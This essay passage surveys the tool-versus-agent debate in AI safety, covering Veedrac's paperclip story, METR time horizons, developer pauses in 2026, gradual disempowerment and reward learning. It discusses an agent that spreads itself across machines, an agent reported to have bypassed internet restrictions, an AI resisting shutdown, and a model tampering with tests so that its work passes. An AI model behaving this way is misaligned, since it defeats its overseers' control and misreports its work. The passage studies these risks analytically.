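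Gwern finds such choices throughout machine learning. Networks do better when they can choose which parts of an input to focus on and how long to keep computing. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, which brought it to professional level, and then became superhuman by playing against itself. Random movements of a robot arm almost never grip anything, so a system that only studies records of them has almost no successes to learn from. A system that can try its best idea, see what happens and improve it will eventually learn to grip.

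He also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose to give only advice, so it can match the tool where action doesn't help and beat it where action does. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to hold back. It also compares only performance, leaving out the harm an agent does while it is learning or after it has learned the wrong thing. A buyer who has to pay for that harm might reasonably prefer the tool.

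"Action" also has a very broad meaning in the examples of learning. A network that chooses which part of a photograph to examine is still a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because it does nothing outside the calculation. AlphaGo had to play to learn, but its owners could use the finished program to show a human player good moves. So better learning is a reason for developers to *train* systems as agents, but not for users to let them act. This doesn't make the tool model safe, because training systems as agents might also produce a mesa-optimizer. Gwern regarded the danger of agent-like planning inside a tool as mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text, could play the part of an agent.

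Drexler disputes the commercial argument as well. He doubts that general agents would add much to a collection of services, and he argues that competition provides little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. Amdahl's law gives him some support. If a board takes a day to approve a plan that will take a year to carry out, removing its review would save only about 0.3% of the total time. However, a trading firm that waited for human approval of every order would lose to its competitors. Baumann (2020), in *Summary of Eric Drexler’s work on reframing AI safety*, cautiously summarizes Drexler's conclusion as the view that humans *might* keep control of high-level strategic decisions, and thinks we should be much more uncertain about AI than Drexler's writing often suggests.

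A lot of work falls between the examples of the board and the trading firm. A programming assistant may take hundreds of small steps in an afternoon, and a person who had to approve each one would do little else. The pressure to drop these approvals is strong, and people usually compromise by setting the task and inspecting the result.

### An agent made of answers

A tool might also produce an agent without anyone having asked for one. Veedrac (2022), in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, imagines a language model with almost every property that a cautious designer could want. It has no wishes and no memory, and each time it runs it can do only about ten seconds' worth of human thinking. It doesn't know what day it is or which computer it is running on. The story then goes as follows:

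1. The user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests two online shops.
2. The user asks for a better way. The model replies with a short program.
3. The program would ask the model for a list of ideas, ask it again for code to carry out each idea, and run all of that code.
4. The user reads the program, sees what it would do and decides not to run it.

Nothing has gone wrong at this point. Veedrac asks what might have happened if the user had run the program. The program might have crashed, or placed a few annoying orders. But one copy of the model might output text saying that the copies are badly coordinated and that later ones should be told how much time is left. To do that, it has to write a new version of the program that started it. Further copies improve the new version, and the programs spread to other machines through access commands saved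 on the first one. Eventually one branch stores its results in a database, becomes much better organized than the others and shuts them down.

The result is an agent that pursues paperclips, built from a model that has no goals. The model wrote the first program because its training had made it good at answering questions, and a program that keeps trying ideas is a good answer to this one. Veedrac therefore argues that the danger comes from how good the answers are, and that agents are only the most convenient way for a good answer to do damage. If the user forbids the model to call itself, it suggests calling another model. If the user asks only for advice about running a factory, the advice may be to build self-replicating machines.

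The later steps of the story could easily fail. If the growing program needs 50 changes in a row and each works 95% of the time, all 50 work only about 8% of the time. Veedrac answers that only one branch has to survive, and with 100 independent branches, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99.9%. But the branches aren't independent, since they all come from the same model and will tend to make the same mistakes.

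The story also needs somebody to run a program that they shouldn't run, and this has become much easier to believe since 2022. Companies now deliberately build agents by putting a language model in a loop where ordinary software runs the commands the model writes and sends back the results. Users of these products agree in advance to let the software run what the model writes, which is step 4 of the story.

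Drexler's answer is to limit the task. In a later post, Drexler contrasts a single agent with an "agency", a group of AI systems with separate roles. The agency's tasks have limits on time and money, it writes out its plans where people can read them, and its planning models treat goals as prompts, which people can change. A limit of one hour and 20 dollars would stop the paperclip program whichever method it had found, so such limits avoid the objection that a model forbidden to use one method will find another. They work only if they are enforced by something the program can't alter. They also don't prevent advice that is dangerous in itself, such as instructions for the self-replicating machines.

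### Users who stop checking

A tool doesn't even need a program to carry out its recommendations if its user follows all of them. Gwern observes that as people trust a tool more, they check its answers less and lose the skill to check them. He calls drivers who follow navigation apps "appendages" of the app. Even an attentive driver and the app form an optimizing system in Flint's sense, but that driver can stop or choose another destination. If drivers no longer look at where they are going, the app's directions determine where the car goes, just as if the app controlled the steering.

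The effects can be bad even when every piece of advice is correct. Gwern mentions Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower. Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a town each morning. One route starts on a narrow road and ends on a wide one, and the other starts on a wide road and ends on a narrow one. A wide road always takes 45 minutes, while a narrow one takes a minute for every 100 cars on it. The drivers divide equally between the routes, so each journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Then an app finds a back street that connects the two narrow roads and takes almost no time. A narrow road never takes more than 40 minutes, so taking both narrow roads is fastest for every driver, whatever the others do. The app recommends this to everyone, and each journey now takes 80 minutes.

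Gwern goes further and suggests that Google Maps is a "secret agent". He assumes that its owner constantly tests different versions on users to increase traffic and advertising revenue. If so, the system as a whole tries out changes, measures how people respond and keeps whatever serves its owner's purposes, even if the route finder itself is exactly what Karnofsky described. This resembles the selection by consequences that Bengio and colleagues want to keep out of their Predictor's training.

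A tool with a careless user is still different from an agent, because the user can start paying attention again and a tool that only calculates routes will do nothing to prevent it, while an agent with its own objective might. The difference shrinks as users lose the ability to judge the advice, or if a company has selected its tool for keeping users dependent. Organizations can slow the loss of that ability, for instance by planting known errors among the recommendations and measuring how many the reviewers catch. The critics in Drexler's collection of services would do some of the checking, though people would then have to decide how far to trust the critics.

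### Limits by rule or by choice

All four arguments describe pressures, which people sometimes resist. Karnofsky had already considered the objection that somebody would build an agent to gain power and outrace other teams. He replied that this person would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety and would be unlikely to use a theory of Friendliness either. He thought the right response would be security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is a fair reply to the institute he was criticizing, but it gives up the idea that tools will prevail by default, since it relies on security measures to stop agents.

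Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters or of many systems failing together may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he says the pressure to adopt them will always be there. A rule against dangerous autonomy therefore has to last and has to apply to competitors as well. A company without a human reviewer has the advantage calculated above over a rival that keeps one, unless the law requires both to have one. Aguirre's liability rules and computing caps are meant to change the incentives in this way.

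Rules can allow some kinds of autonomy and restrict others. Drexler distinguishes between participating in a process, guiding it and monitoring it, and he thinks people can guide and monitor AI research from outside its fast inner loop. A regulator could let an agent correct spelling mistakes unsupervised for a week and still require two signatures before it moves money. Such a rule is much easier to defend against commercial pressure than a general ban on agents, because companies would give up speed only where a mistake would be serious.

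### The 2012 forecast in late 2026

Karnofsky based his forecast on the claim that practically all software could run as a tool and usually did, and on his guess that programmers could separate the step of scoring possible actions from the step of taking them.

Yudkowsky challenged the claim about software at the time, pointing out that computers reallocate memory and cars change the fuel mix without anyone's permission. He argued that people notice the small part of software that prompts them for a decision and overlook the rest, which runs without human advice because the advice isn't worth the trouble of getting. These examples count against the claim about what software *usually* does. Programmers could still make a car that asked the driver about the fuel mix, but nobody would buy it, and the forecast depends on what people want.

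The forecast still held up fairly well for a while. The chatbots of 2022 and 2023 covered a huge range of subjects but did little beyond answering questions when asked, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that general ability requires an agent.

The clearest measurements of what has happened since come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives AI agents tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). Its figures imply that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, or grown about 17-fold a year. By May 2026, METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed at least 16 hours for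 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

A horizon of 16 hours means that the model fails half of the tasks that take skilled people 16 hours, though the model's own working time may differ. It would complete a project that required success on three such tasks about one time in eight. METR's tasks are mostly about software and have clear criteria for success, unlike much ordinary work. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, which METR published in March 2026, describes a correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so the chart can't show how far past that point the newest models have got.

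Companies do use these agents. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 40% of firms with revenue above a billion dollars said they were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms that reported any effect of AI on their earnings stayed at 37%. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Humans supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it.

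People are still involved, however. According to Help Net Security's September report *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

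Developers have also begun to hold agents back. In August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In September, after an agent got past restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause training, evaluation and inference "with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). Despite the name, a model with "tool use" is an agent in Karnofsky's sense, because it can operate a browser or a command line, for example. Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope.

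Karnofsky turned out to be wrong about what companies would build and customers would want, and Gwern's commercial argument predicted this much better. People still disagree about whether any present system counts as AGI, but developers most want to use the most capable systems as agents. Karnofsky was closer to the truth about what is possible. Separate software carries out the commands that a language model writes, so engineers can still remove the step that acts, as OpenAI could by switching off tool use. The other half of his design, a list of scored actions for the user to inspect, is harder to get because a language model doesn't display one.

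The pauses fit Gwern's concession that fear may slow agents down. They show that developers can choose to limit autonomy. But the developers paused only after agents had caused trouble, and OpenAI intends to resume training once it is confident in additional safeguards.

### Long tasks and what goes on inside

MIRI had connected ChatGPT's apparent lack of goals with its weakness at long tasks. Now that AI systems can do long tasks, it is tempting to conclude that they have become optimizers. A simple calculation shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose a 16-hour task consists of 192 steps of five minutes each, and a single failure ruins everything. A system that completes each step with probability $p$ then succeeds half the time if

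$$p^{192}=0.5,\qquad p\approx 0.9964$$

For a one-hour task of 12 such steps, the corresponding success rate per step, $p$, is about 0.944. So a model's horizon could rise from one hour to 16 hours because its failure rate per step fell from 5.6% to 0.4%, with no change in how it worked. It might be an amortised optimizer, in Millidge's sense, that had learned better responses to each kind of step.

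Real tasks aren't already divided into steps, and one mistake rarely ruins the whole task. An agent has to decide what to do next, notice when a test fails and try another approach. This is steering, so success on long tasks does support the weaker claim that Yudkowsky and Soares derive from hard problems. In Flint's terms, the agent and the files it works on form an optimizing system. But part of the steering may come from outside the model. The user writes the goal, and the loop calls the model until the work is finished, giving it the goal and the record of earlier steps each time. A model with no lasting objective could therefore pursue the same target for days.

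Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by a search inside the network, guided by an objective represented there. METR doesn't measure this. Two agents could have identical time horizons even if one had such an objective and the other took every goal from its instructions. They would behave differently if the user replaced the goal halfway through the task or tried to shut the agent down before it had finished.

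## Dangers that need no optimizer

Suppose every AI agent takes its goals from its instructions and none has an objective of its own. Premise 1 of the argument for danger would be false, and nobody would need to fear a machine that hides its plans or resists being switched off. But people could still use AI to do terrible things, rely on it where it fails, or hand so much of the economy and government over to it that they lose their influence over both. Other arguments concern AI systems that want ordinary things but don't maximize any of them.

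### Misuse and accidents

When people misuse AI, the harmful objective is theirs. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, say that AI makes harm easier to cause, since a terrorist group that can automate an attack doesn't have to recruit experts who share its beliefs. They mention Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and considered too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting security holes. Misuse requires a capable AI that does what it is told, so a perfectly obedient tool would be very useful to an attacker.

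Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that training AI to refuse harmful requests can't be the main defence against misuse, because whether a request is harmful depends on facts the model doesn't have. Someone planning to break into a company's computers might ask for a list of employees who post personal details online, then for a friendly email to each of them. A marketing department might ask for the same things. The steps become an attack only when the attacker's own software combines them. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most of the defences where the attack arrives, such as email filters and browser warnings. For biological weapons, they would check who buys dangerous materials.

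Accidents can happen without a harmful objective. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already noticed.

Such failures get much worse when everyone relies on the same system. Suppose 100 hospitals use different tools, each of which breaks down on a random 1% of days. On an average day one hospital has a problem, and there is practically never a day when all of them do. If they all use the same model, the average stays the same, but on three or four days a year every hospital has a problem at once. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when many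 computers shared the same weaknesses.

The safeguards come from ordinary engineering. Designers can give each system only the access it needs, keep a backup, and add circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong, as regulators did for stock trading after the Flash Crash of 2010. People who fear optimizers want many of the same safeguards, but need them to work even when the system is trying to defeat them. That makes testing much harder, because engineers can test a circuit breaker against a fault by causing the fault, while an optimizer might recognize the test and behave well until it ends.

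### The normal-technology view

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can be important. By calling AI normal, they mean that it will change society at a speed set by people and institutions, because somebody has to turn new methods into products and organizations have to learn to use them. After Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. Similarly, one study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use took up 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

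Narayanan and Kapoor reply to the optimizer argument that greater capability leads to a loss of control only if AI systems gain power and then use it against us. They say people who worry about superintelligence have largely given up on keeping power from capable systems, and rely on aligning the systems' goals with ours. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on keeping power from the systems instead. An organization normally gives a system important decisions only after the system has handled minor ones well. If a robot were told to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owner would switch it off and have it redesigned.

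OpenAI's decision to drop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests fits this account. A system that behaved well only until it had enough power would be a harder case. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a system's insides and use other AI to catch it lying. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero, as further observations did for an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth. But their main safeguard works best if premise 1 is false. A good record on small decisions is evidence of how a tool will handle larger ones, but it is much weaker evidence when the system has a reason to create a good impression.

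The evidence on slow adoption is mixed. In McKinsey's survey, more large firms were scaling up agents than a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on earnings hadn't changed, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But AI companies have adopted their own products much faster, and Claude writes most of the code that Anthropic merges. Slow adoption by hospitals and insurers won't help if the danger arises inside those companies. Narayanan and Kapoor think that risks come mainly from deployment rather than development, but a company that lets agents act on its own systems is both developing and deploying AI.

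Slow adoption also doesn't stop attackers, who don't have to wait for an organization to change its habits. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their case on misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. They are fairly optimistic because automated tools have long found security holes on a scale no person could match, and defenders made better use of them even though they were free to everyone. This was partly because defenders had fuller access to the systems they were testing. But the early internet had a period when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites, and many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now.

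The optimizer and tool models lead to opposite policies on who should have powerful AI. If a single uncontrollable system could end human control, it makes sense to limit development to a few closely watched developers, using licences and bans on publishing AI models. Narayanan and Kapoor call this nonproliferation and prefer resilience, the ability of society to absorb shocks and recover. They argue that dependence on a few companies' models creates single points of failure, and that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions would delay access only briefly.

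Most of the proposals in "AI as Normal Technology", such as incident reporting, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would be useful under either model. The main conflict is over publishing powerful AI systems, which would help defenders if AI is a normal technology but could let an uncontrollable system loose if it isn't. The paper favours going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course, although nobody can recall a system once people have copied it. It also acknowledges that governments have done little to build resilience, which weakens the case for relying on resilience as a defence.

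### Losing influence by degrees

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to worsen inequality and the concentration of power, but they doubt that this could threaten humanity's existence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that it could. It starts by observing that economies and governments serve people fairly well, partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. A less visible reason is that neither can function without people. Labour receives about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Firms have to sell things people want, and people can afford those things because other firms need their work.

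AI that did nearly every job better and more cheaply would break this circle. Firms that kept their staff, or insisted on closely supervising the AI, would lose to firms that didn't. Governments would have much less reason to protect wages once taxes on them supplied little revenue. If wage taxes supply 80% of a government's revenue, a policy that cuts wages by a tenth costs it 8% of its revenue. If they supply only 5%, the same policy costs it 0.5%. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can be less responsive to them. Even a dictator has to take into account that human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated army would remove that check.

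They make a similar argument about culture. Ideologies that ruined their own communities have tended to disappear with those communities. If AI systems can create and spread ideas without us, a harmful ideology could survive even if it destroyed the people who believed it.

Gradual loss of control does not require an AI that seeks power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies it as unintentional and lists the involvement of many agents, with no single defining event, as its main characteristic. Each AI might do exactly what its user asked, so aligning every system with its user would not be enough to prevent it, although that would have prevented the disaster in the paperclip story.

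The obvious remedies may also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs them.

The firms that make the most money survive competition, whatever else they do, so competition selects for profit much as the trading program in an earlier example did. The economy then optimizes an imperfect score, even if no AI has an objective of its own. However, Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy that spends almost everything on computing for purposes that don't matter to people. If AI has no goals of its own, somebody still owns those computers and could use them for something else. A world of tools seems more likely to end with a few owners holding nearly all the power, which would be terrible for everyone else but wouldn't disempower humanity as a whole.

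The owners would lose control too only if they stopped making decisions. That could happen if investors who overruled their AI regularly earned less than those who didn't, or if, as Kulveit and colleagues suggest, some AI systems effectively came to own themselves. Gwern described the same competitive pressure, and it is plausible. But an owner who has stopped deciding can start again, at least while the law gives the owner that right and officials enforce it.

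The account also assumes that AI keeps improving until it can replace people almost everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while firms still needed people for a third of all work, the circle of wages and spending would weaken but continue.

Kulveit and colleagues want governments and researchers to measure human influence, for instance by tracking AI's share of GDP and the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. They also propose limiting the influence AI can accumulate, strengthening people's control over institutions, and studying how to align whole societies. Searching a network for a hidden objective is a natural precaution under the optimizer model, but it would do little here because there may be no such objective to find. The proposed alternatives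 are still vague, though, and Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

### Rivals with ordinary aims

Salib, who co-wrote the AI Frontiers essay on paperclip maximizers, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein reject the classic argument's strange goals but still expect AI to have goals. Their argument applies to any AI that has goals somewhat in conflict with ours, can reason strategically, and has at least moderate power in the world. Humans have all three features, and as the AI Frontiers essay points out, we still fight wars over scarce resources even though we are fairly well aligned with one another.

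Salib and Goldstein argue that current law would push people and such systems into a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by attacking even though both would be better off at peace. For example, each side might get 3 points if both keep the peace. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 4 and leaves the opponent with 0, and if both attack, each gets 1. Whatever the other side does, a side gets 1 more point by attacking than by keeping the peace.

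The law matters because it makes an AI its developer's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would rather have one that shares 80%, so the company will want to switch off or reprogram the AI it has. This gives the AI the usual reason to resist. Threatening to punish it doesn't help, because it already expects to be shut down. A promise never to shut it down isn't credible, since people could break that promise later.

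Salib and Goldstein expect the contract and property rights described earlier to change these incentives. Courts can enforce small bargains, such as computing power in exchange for a cancer drug, but not a treaty against extermination, because the victims of a breach would not be alive to sue. Suppose continued trade adds 5 to the value of peace for each side, making it worth 8. Keeping the peace is now the better choice if the other side has a more than 20% chance of doing the same. Attacking is still the best response to an attacker, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

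This account explicitly keeps premises 1 and 2. It needs AI systems that make long-term plans for goals of their own, so it gives no reason to fear a pure tool. It doesn't assume maximization or superintelligence, which changes the remedy. Anyone who expects a paperclip maximizer will see property rights as a way of funding it. If total victory were worth 100 to the AI instead of 4, because it had a use for every atom on Earth, a gain of 5 from trade wouldn't prevent conflict. Rights are a much better safeguard against rivals with limited wants. Salib and Goldstein reply that where rights would make a difference, they should on average make things safer.

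The proposal also conflicts with the worry about gradual disempowerment, since AI systems that own property could buy up land and energy. Salib and Goldstein reply that people may have something to sell even if AI becomes better at every task, because an AI whose time is extremely valuable gains by leaving less valuable work to humans. This principle, called comparative advantage, shows that both sides can gain from trade, but it doesn't show that a person's wage will cover the cost of food, especially if AI systems are bidding for the farmland.

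### The anthill

Another argument assumes even less unity of purpose than Salib and Goldstein's. Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper reported that AI models' errors often vary from one attempt to the next, and suggested that future failures might look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. A forum reply, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, disputes this reading, and one of its commenters argues that the danger never depended on a single goal. On this view, anything like a mind will have some opinions about how things should be, and if it is far more capable than humans, their opinions won't matter for long, just as ants' opinions wouldn't matter to a person living next to their anthill.

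People rarely have one overriding project. One commenter gives the example of taking up acrobatics without connecting it to the rest of one's life. Yet humans are far more dangerous to other species than a worm is, although a worm may be better organized around its few aims. Another commenter adds that a sufficiently more intelligent agent can permanently disempower a more coherent one. The more intelligent agent could work on making its preferences more consistent, but it may gain more by acting on the preferences it has.

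The risks from unrelated projects could add up. Suppose a far more capable party starts 1,000 projects, each with an independent 1% chance of destroying something people can't live without. The chance that at least one does so is more than 99.99%, even though no project is aimed at people and the projects share no common purpose.

This argument still requires goals, but in a weaker form. The party needs preferences that last long enough to act on, and a model that takes every goal from its prompt has none. The preferences must also conflict with what people need. We build over anthills because we mostly don't care about ants, but we spare animals we do care about. So the argument doesn't need the strong pursuit of an objective in premise 3, but it depends heavily on premise 2, that AI will want different things, and on premise 4, that it will be capable enough to get its way.

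Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute premise 4. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them, so the right comparison would be with ants that have their own bulldozers. This is a good answer if the people's AI is about as capable as the rival AI and reliably works for them, but it fails if their own AI is the one with different preferences.

If the anthill argument is right, making an AI less of a maximizer won't help much. A quantilizer vastly more capable than humans could still ruin us if its ordinary behaviour took no account of us. We would have to make sure such a system cared about us, or avoid building it. The commenter favours a very long ban on AGI.

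### Whether people could put things right

Someone who holds the optimizer model can accept that all these dangers are real and still think most of them are smaller than the danger from an optimizer. A faulty hospital tool doesn't hide its faults, and a company that has relied too much on AI can hire people again. Even a terrible attack usually leaves survivors who can rebuild. An optimizer that has taken control will stop every attempt to correct the mistake, so it deserves special attention even if it is less likely.

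This is convincing for most accidents and much misuse. It doesn't apply to Salib and Goldstein's rivals or to the anthill, because in both cases the AI has preferences and may defend them. The optimizer side could reasonably claim both as versions of its own argument. Misuse can also be irreversible without anyone resisting. If a terrorist used AI to design a pandemic virus, the virus would keep spreading after the terrorist was caught and the AI switched off.

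Kulveit and colleagues think gradual disempowerment would also weaken people's ability to correct mistakes. People who had lost their wages would have less money to influence politics, companies that profited from AI would have more, and better surveillance would make protest harder.

A slow danger gives people more time than a sudden takeover, but much of that time may be of little use if they keep losing influence. For example, if the chance of successful reform stays at 10% a year, the chance of reform within 20 years is about 88%. If it starts at 10% but halves every year as people lose influence, the chance that reform ever succeeds is only about 19%, and most of that comes from the first two years.

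## What the behaviour of language models shows

People's ability to correct an advanced AI depends largely on whether it has a lasting aim that correction would frustrate. Most of the evidence on this comes from language models. They are first trained to predict text, which gives them no obvious reason to have aims. But developers then train them further and use them as agents, and some of those agents have done things nobody asked for.

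### The model and its characters

Much of the human writing that a language model learns to predict is about people who want things. To continue a story about a smuggler, the model has to predict how he will plan his route and what he will do when a guard refuses a bribe. The text it produces therefore contains goal-directed planning, and if the plan is good, a reader could carry it out.

Simulator theory, the view behind *Simulators vs Agents*, distinguishes the smuggler from the model that writes him. The model is usually compared to the laws of physics, which govern both people and rocks but don't have anyone's goals. The philosopher David Chalmers similarly compared GPT-3 to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents. Given a different prompt, the same network writes as a customs officer. If the scene changes, the smuggler disappears, and nothing in the network's training favoured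 keeping him.

The difference between predicting a character and adopting its goal is clearest when the character is likely to fail. Suppose that the villain loses in nine out of ten stories where he explains his plan to the hero. A good predictor can write his clever scheming but will usually have him lose, whereas a system that had adopted his goal would have him win.

*Agents, Tools, and Simulators* makes a similar point by comparing two hypothetical chess networks, one trained to imitate grandmasters and the other trained by reinforcement learning to win. Both would look as if they were trying to win. But if 30% of grandmasters miss a winning sacrifice in some position, a perfect imitator will also miss it 30% of the time, while the other network should play it once it is able to find it. The imitator is also much less likely to win in a way that no human has tried, which is the kind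 of surprise that worries proponents of the optimizer model.

Imitation isn't necessarily safe. According to *Simulators vs Agents*, a model may behave well because it simulates well-behaved characters and not because it is aligned, and it can simulate deceptive characters too. A simulated villain with access to a bank account could do real damage during a conversation. But under simulator theory, there is no longer a reason to expect the model to have one aim behind all its characters. Premise 1, that capable AI systems will pursue objectives, would then apply only to a character for the length of a conversation, not to the model itself.

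Products such as Claude and ChatGPT mostly present one character, a helpful assistant. *The Persona Selection Model*, by the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), proposes that initial training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them. Talking to the assistant would then be roughly like talking to a character in a story the model is writing. The paper recommends adding good examples of AI characters to the training data, which makes sense if the assistant is partly built from stories about AI.

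Anthropic's *Persona selection model* expresses confidence that this explains an important part of how assistants behave, but leaves two questions open. One is whether later training also gives the model goals that don't belong to any character. The other is whether longer and more intensive later training makes models less like characters, since models learn to simulate characters in their initial training. Developers have been increasing that kind of later training, so the simulator view may fit the agents of 2026 less well than the chatbots of 2023.

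### What reinforcement learning changes

In the initial training, the model's predictions never affect the text it sees next, so it gains nothing by steering that text. In reinforcement learning, however, the model takes many steps, and each step changes what it sees afterwards. The training procedure grades the result, so the model now gains by steering what it sees towards a result that gets a high grade.

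In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner, who also worked on the power-seeking theorems, argues that systems trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake. He also argues that we shouldn't think of reward as a utility function, which ranks outcomes, because what reward does is change the network. In his example, rewarding a system for picking up trash strengthens whatever parts of it recognized the trash, moved towards it and put it away. The system could end up caring about trash, or just having good habits around it, without caring about the reward.

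Training can make a behaviour more common because it succeeds, without the model seeing or wanting the reward. Suppose a programming model tries to fix a bug honestly in 90% of its attempts and tampers with the test in the other 10%. The honest attempts pass the test 20% of the time, and the tampering always passes. If each round of training makes the model copy the mix of its successful attempts, the share of tampering rises from 10% to 36% after one round, 74% after two and 93% after three.

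Turner's argument is convincing against the writers he was answering, who treated reward-seeking as almost part of the definition of reinforcement learning. It is weaker as a prediction about very capable models. Critics reply that a model trained on thousands of tasks gets a high score in all of them by working out what the grader rewards, so a general interest in grades may be the simplest thing for it to learn. They also point out that some reinforcement learning systems contain a component that only predicts future reward. One critic says Turner's claim covers only a narrow and largely obsolete class of systems, and that reward is the target for modern language models.

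Both sides accept that reward changes the network. They disagree about what the network ends up pursuing, which is the red-door problem from the discussion of mesa-optimizers. Turner's argument therefore doesn't show that the result will be harmless, because a model that pursues the wrong outcome in the world could be as dangerous as one that pursues a high score.

### Measuring how models fail

One way to look for a hidden objective is to give a model the same task many times, because a system that competently pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, used this method to test whether models fail by pursuing unintended goals or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

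They divide a model's error into two parts. Bias is how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\sum_i \text{variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i \text{error}(q_i)}$$

Here $q_i$ runs over the questions. A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a score of 1 means its mistakes cancel out on average.

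For example, suppose ten automatic tests check a program that a model has written. One model always fails the same two tests, while another fails two random tests each time. Both have an average error of 0.2 per test. The first model's error is all bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second model passes each test 80% of the time, which gives a squared bias of 0.04, a variance of 0.16 and an error-incoherence of 0.8.

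Hägele and colleagues score programming tasks in this way. For multiple-choice questions, they use a version for probabilities. If $f$ holds the probabilities a model gives to the options in one attempt, and $y$ puts all the probability on the correct option, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f(\text{correct})\big]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y\,\|\,\bar f)+\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar f\,\|\,f)\big]$$

The terms on the right are the bias and the variance. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and $\bar f$ is the average of the attempts, calculated by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities and rescaling the results to sum to 1. If a model gives the correct one of two options a probability of 0.9 in one attempt and 0.1 in another, the average is 0.5. The error is 1.20, with 0.69 from bias and 0.51 from variance, so the error-incoherence is 0.51/1.20, or about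 0.42.

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If a new model reduces squared bias from 0.10 to 0.01 and variance from 0.10 to 0.03, error-incoherence rises from 50% to 75%.

| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Old model | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| New model | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.75 |

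The new model has a fifth of the old model's error, and its answers vary less. It is "more incoherent" only because its consistent errors shrank even faster than the variation did.

### Longer reasoning, less consistent errors

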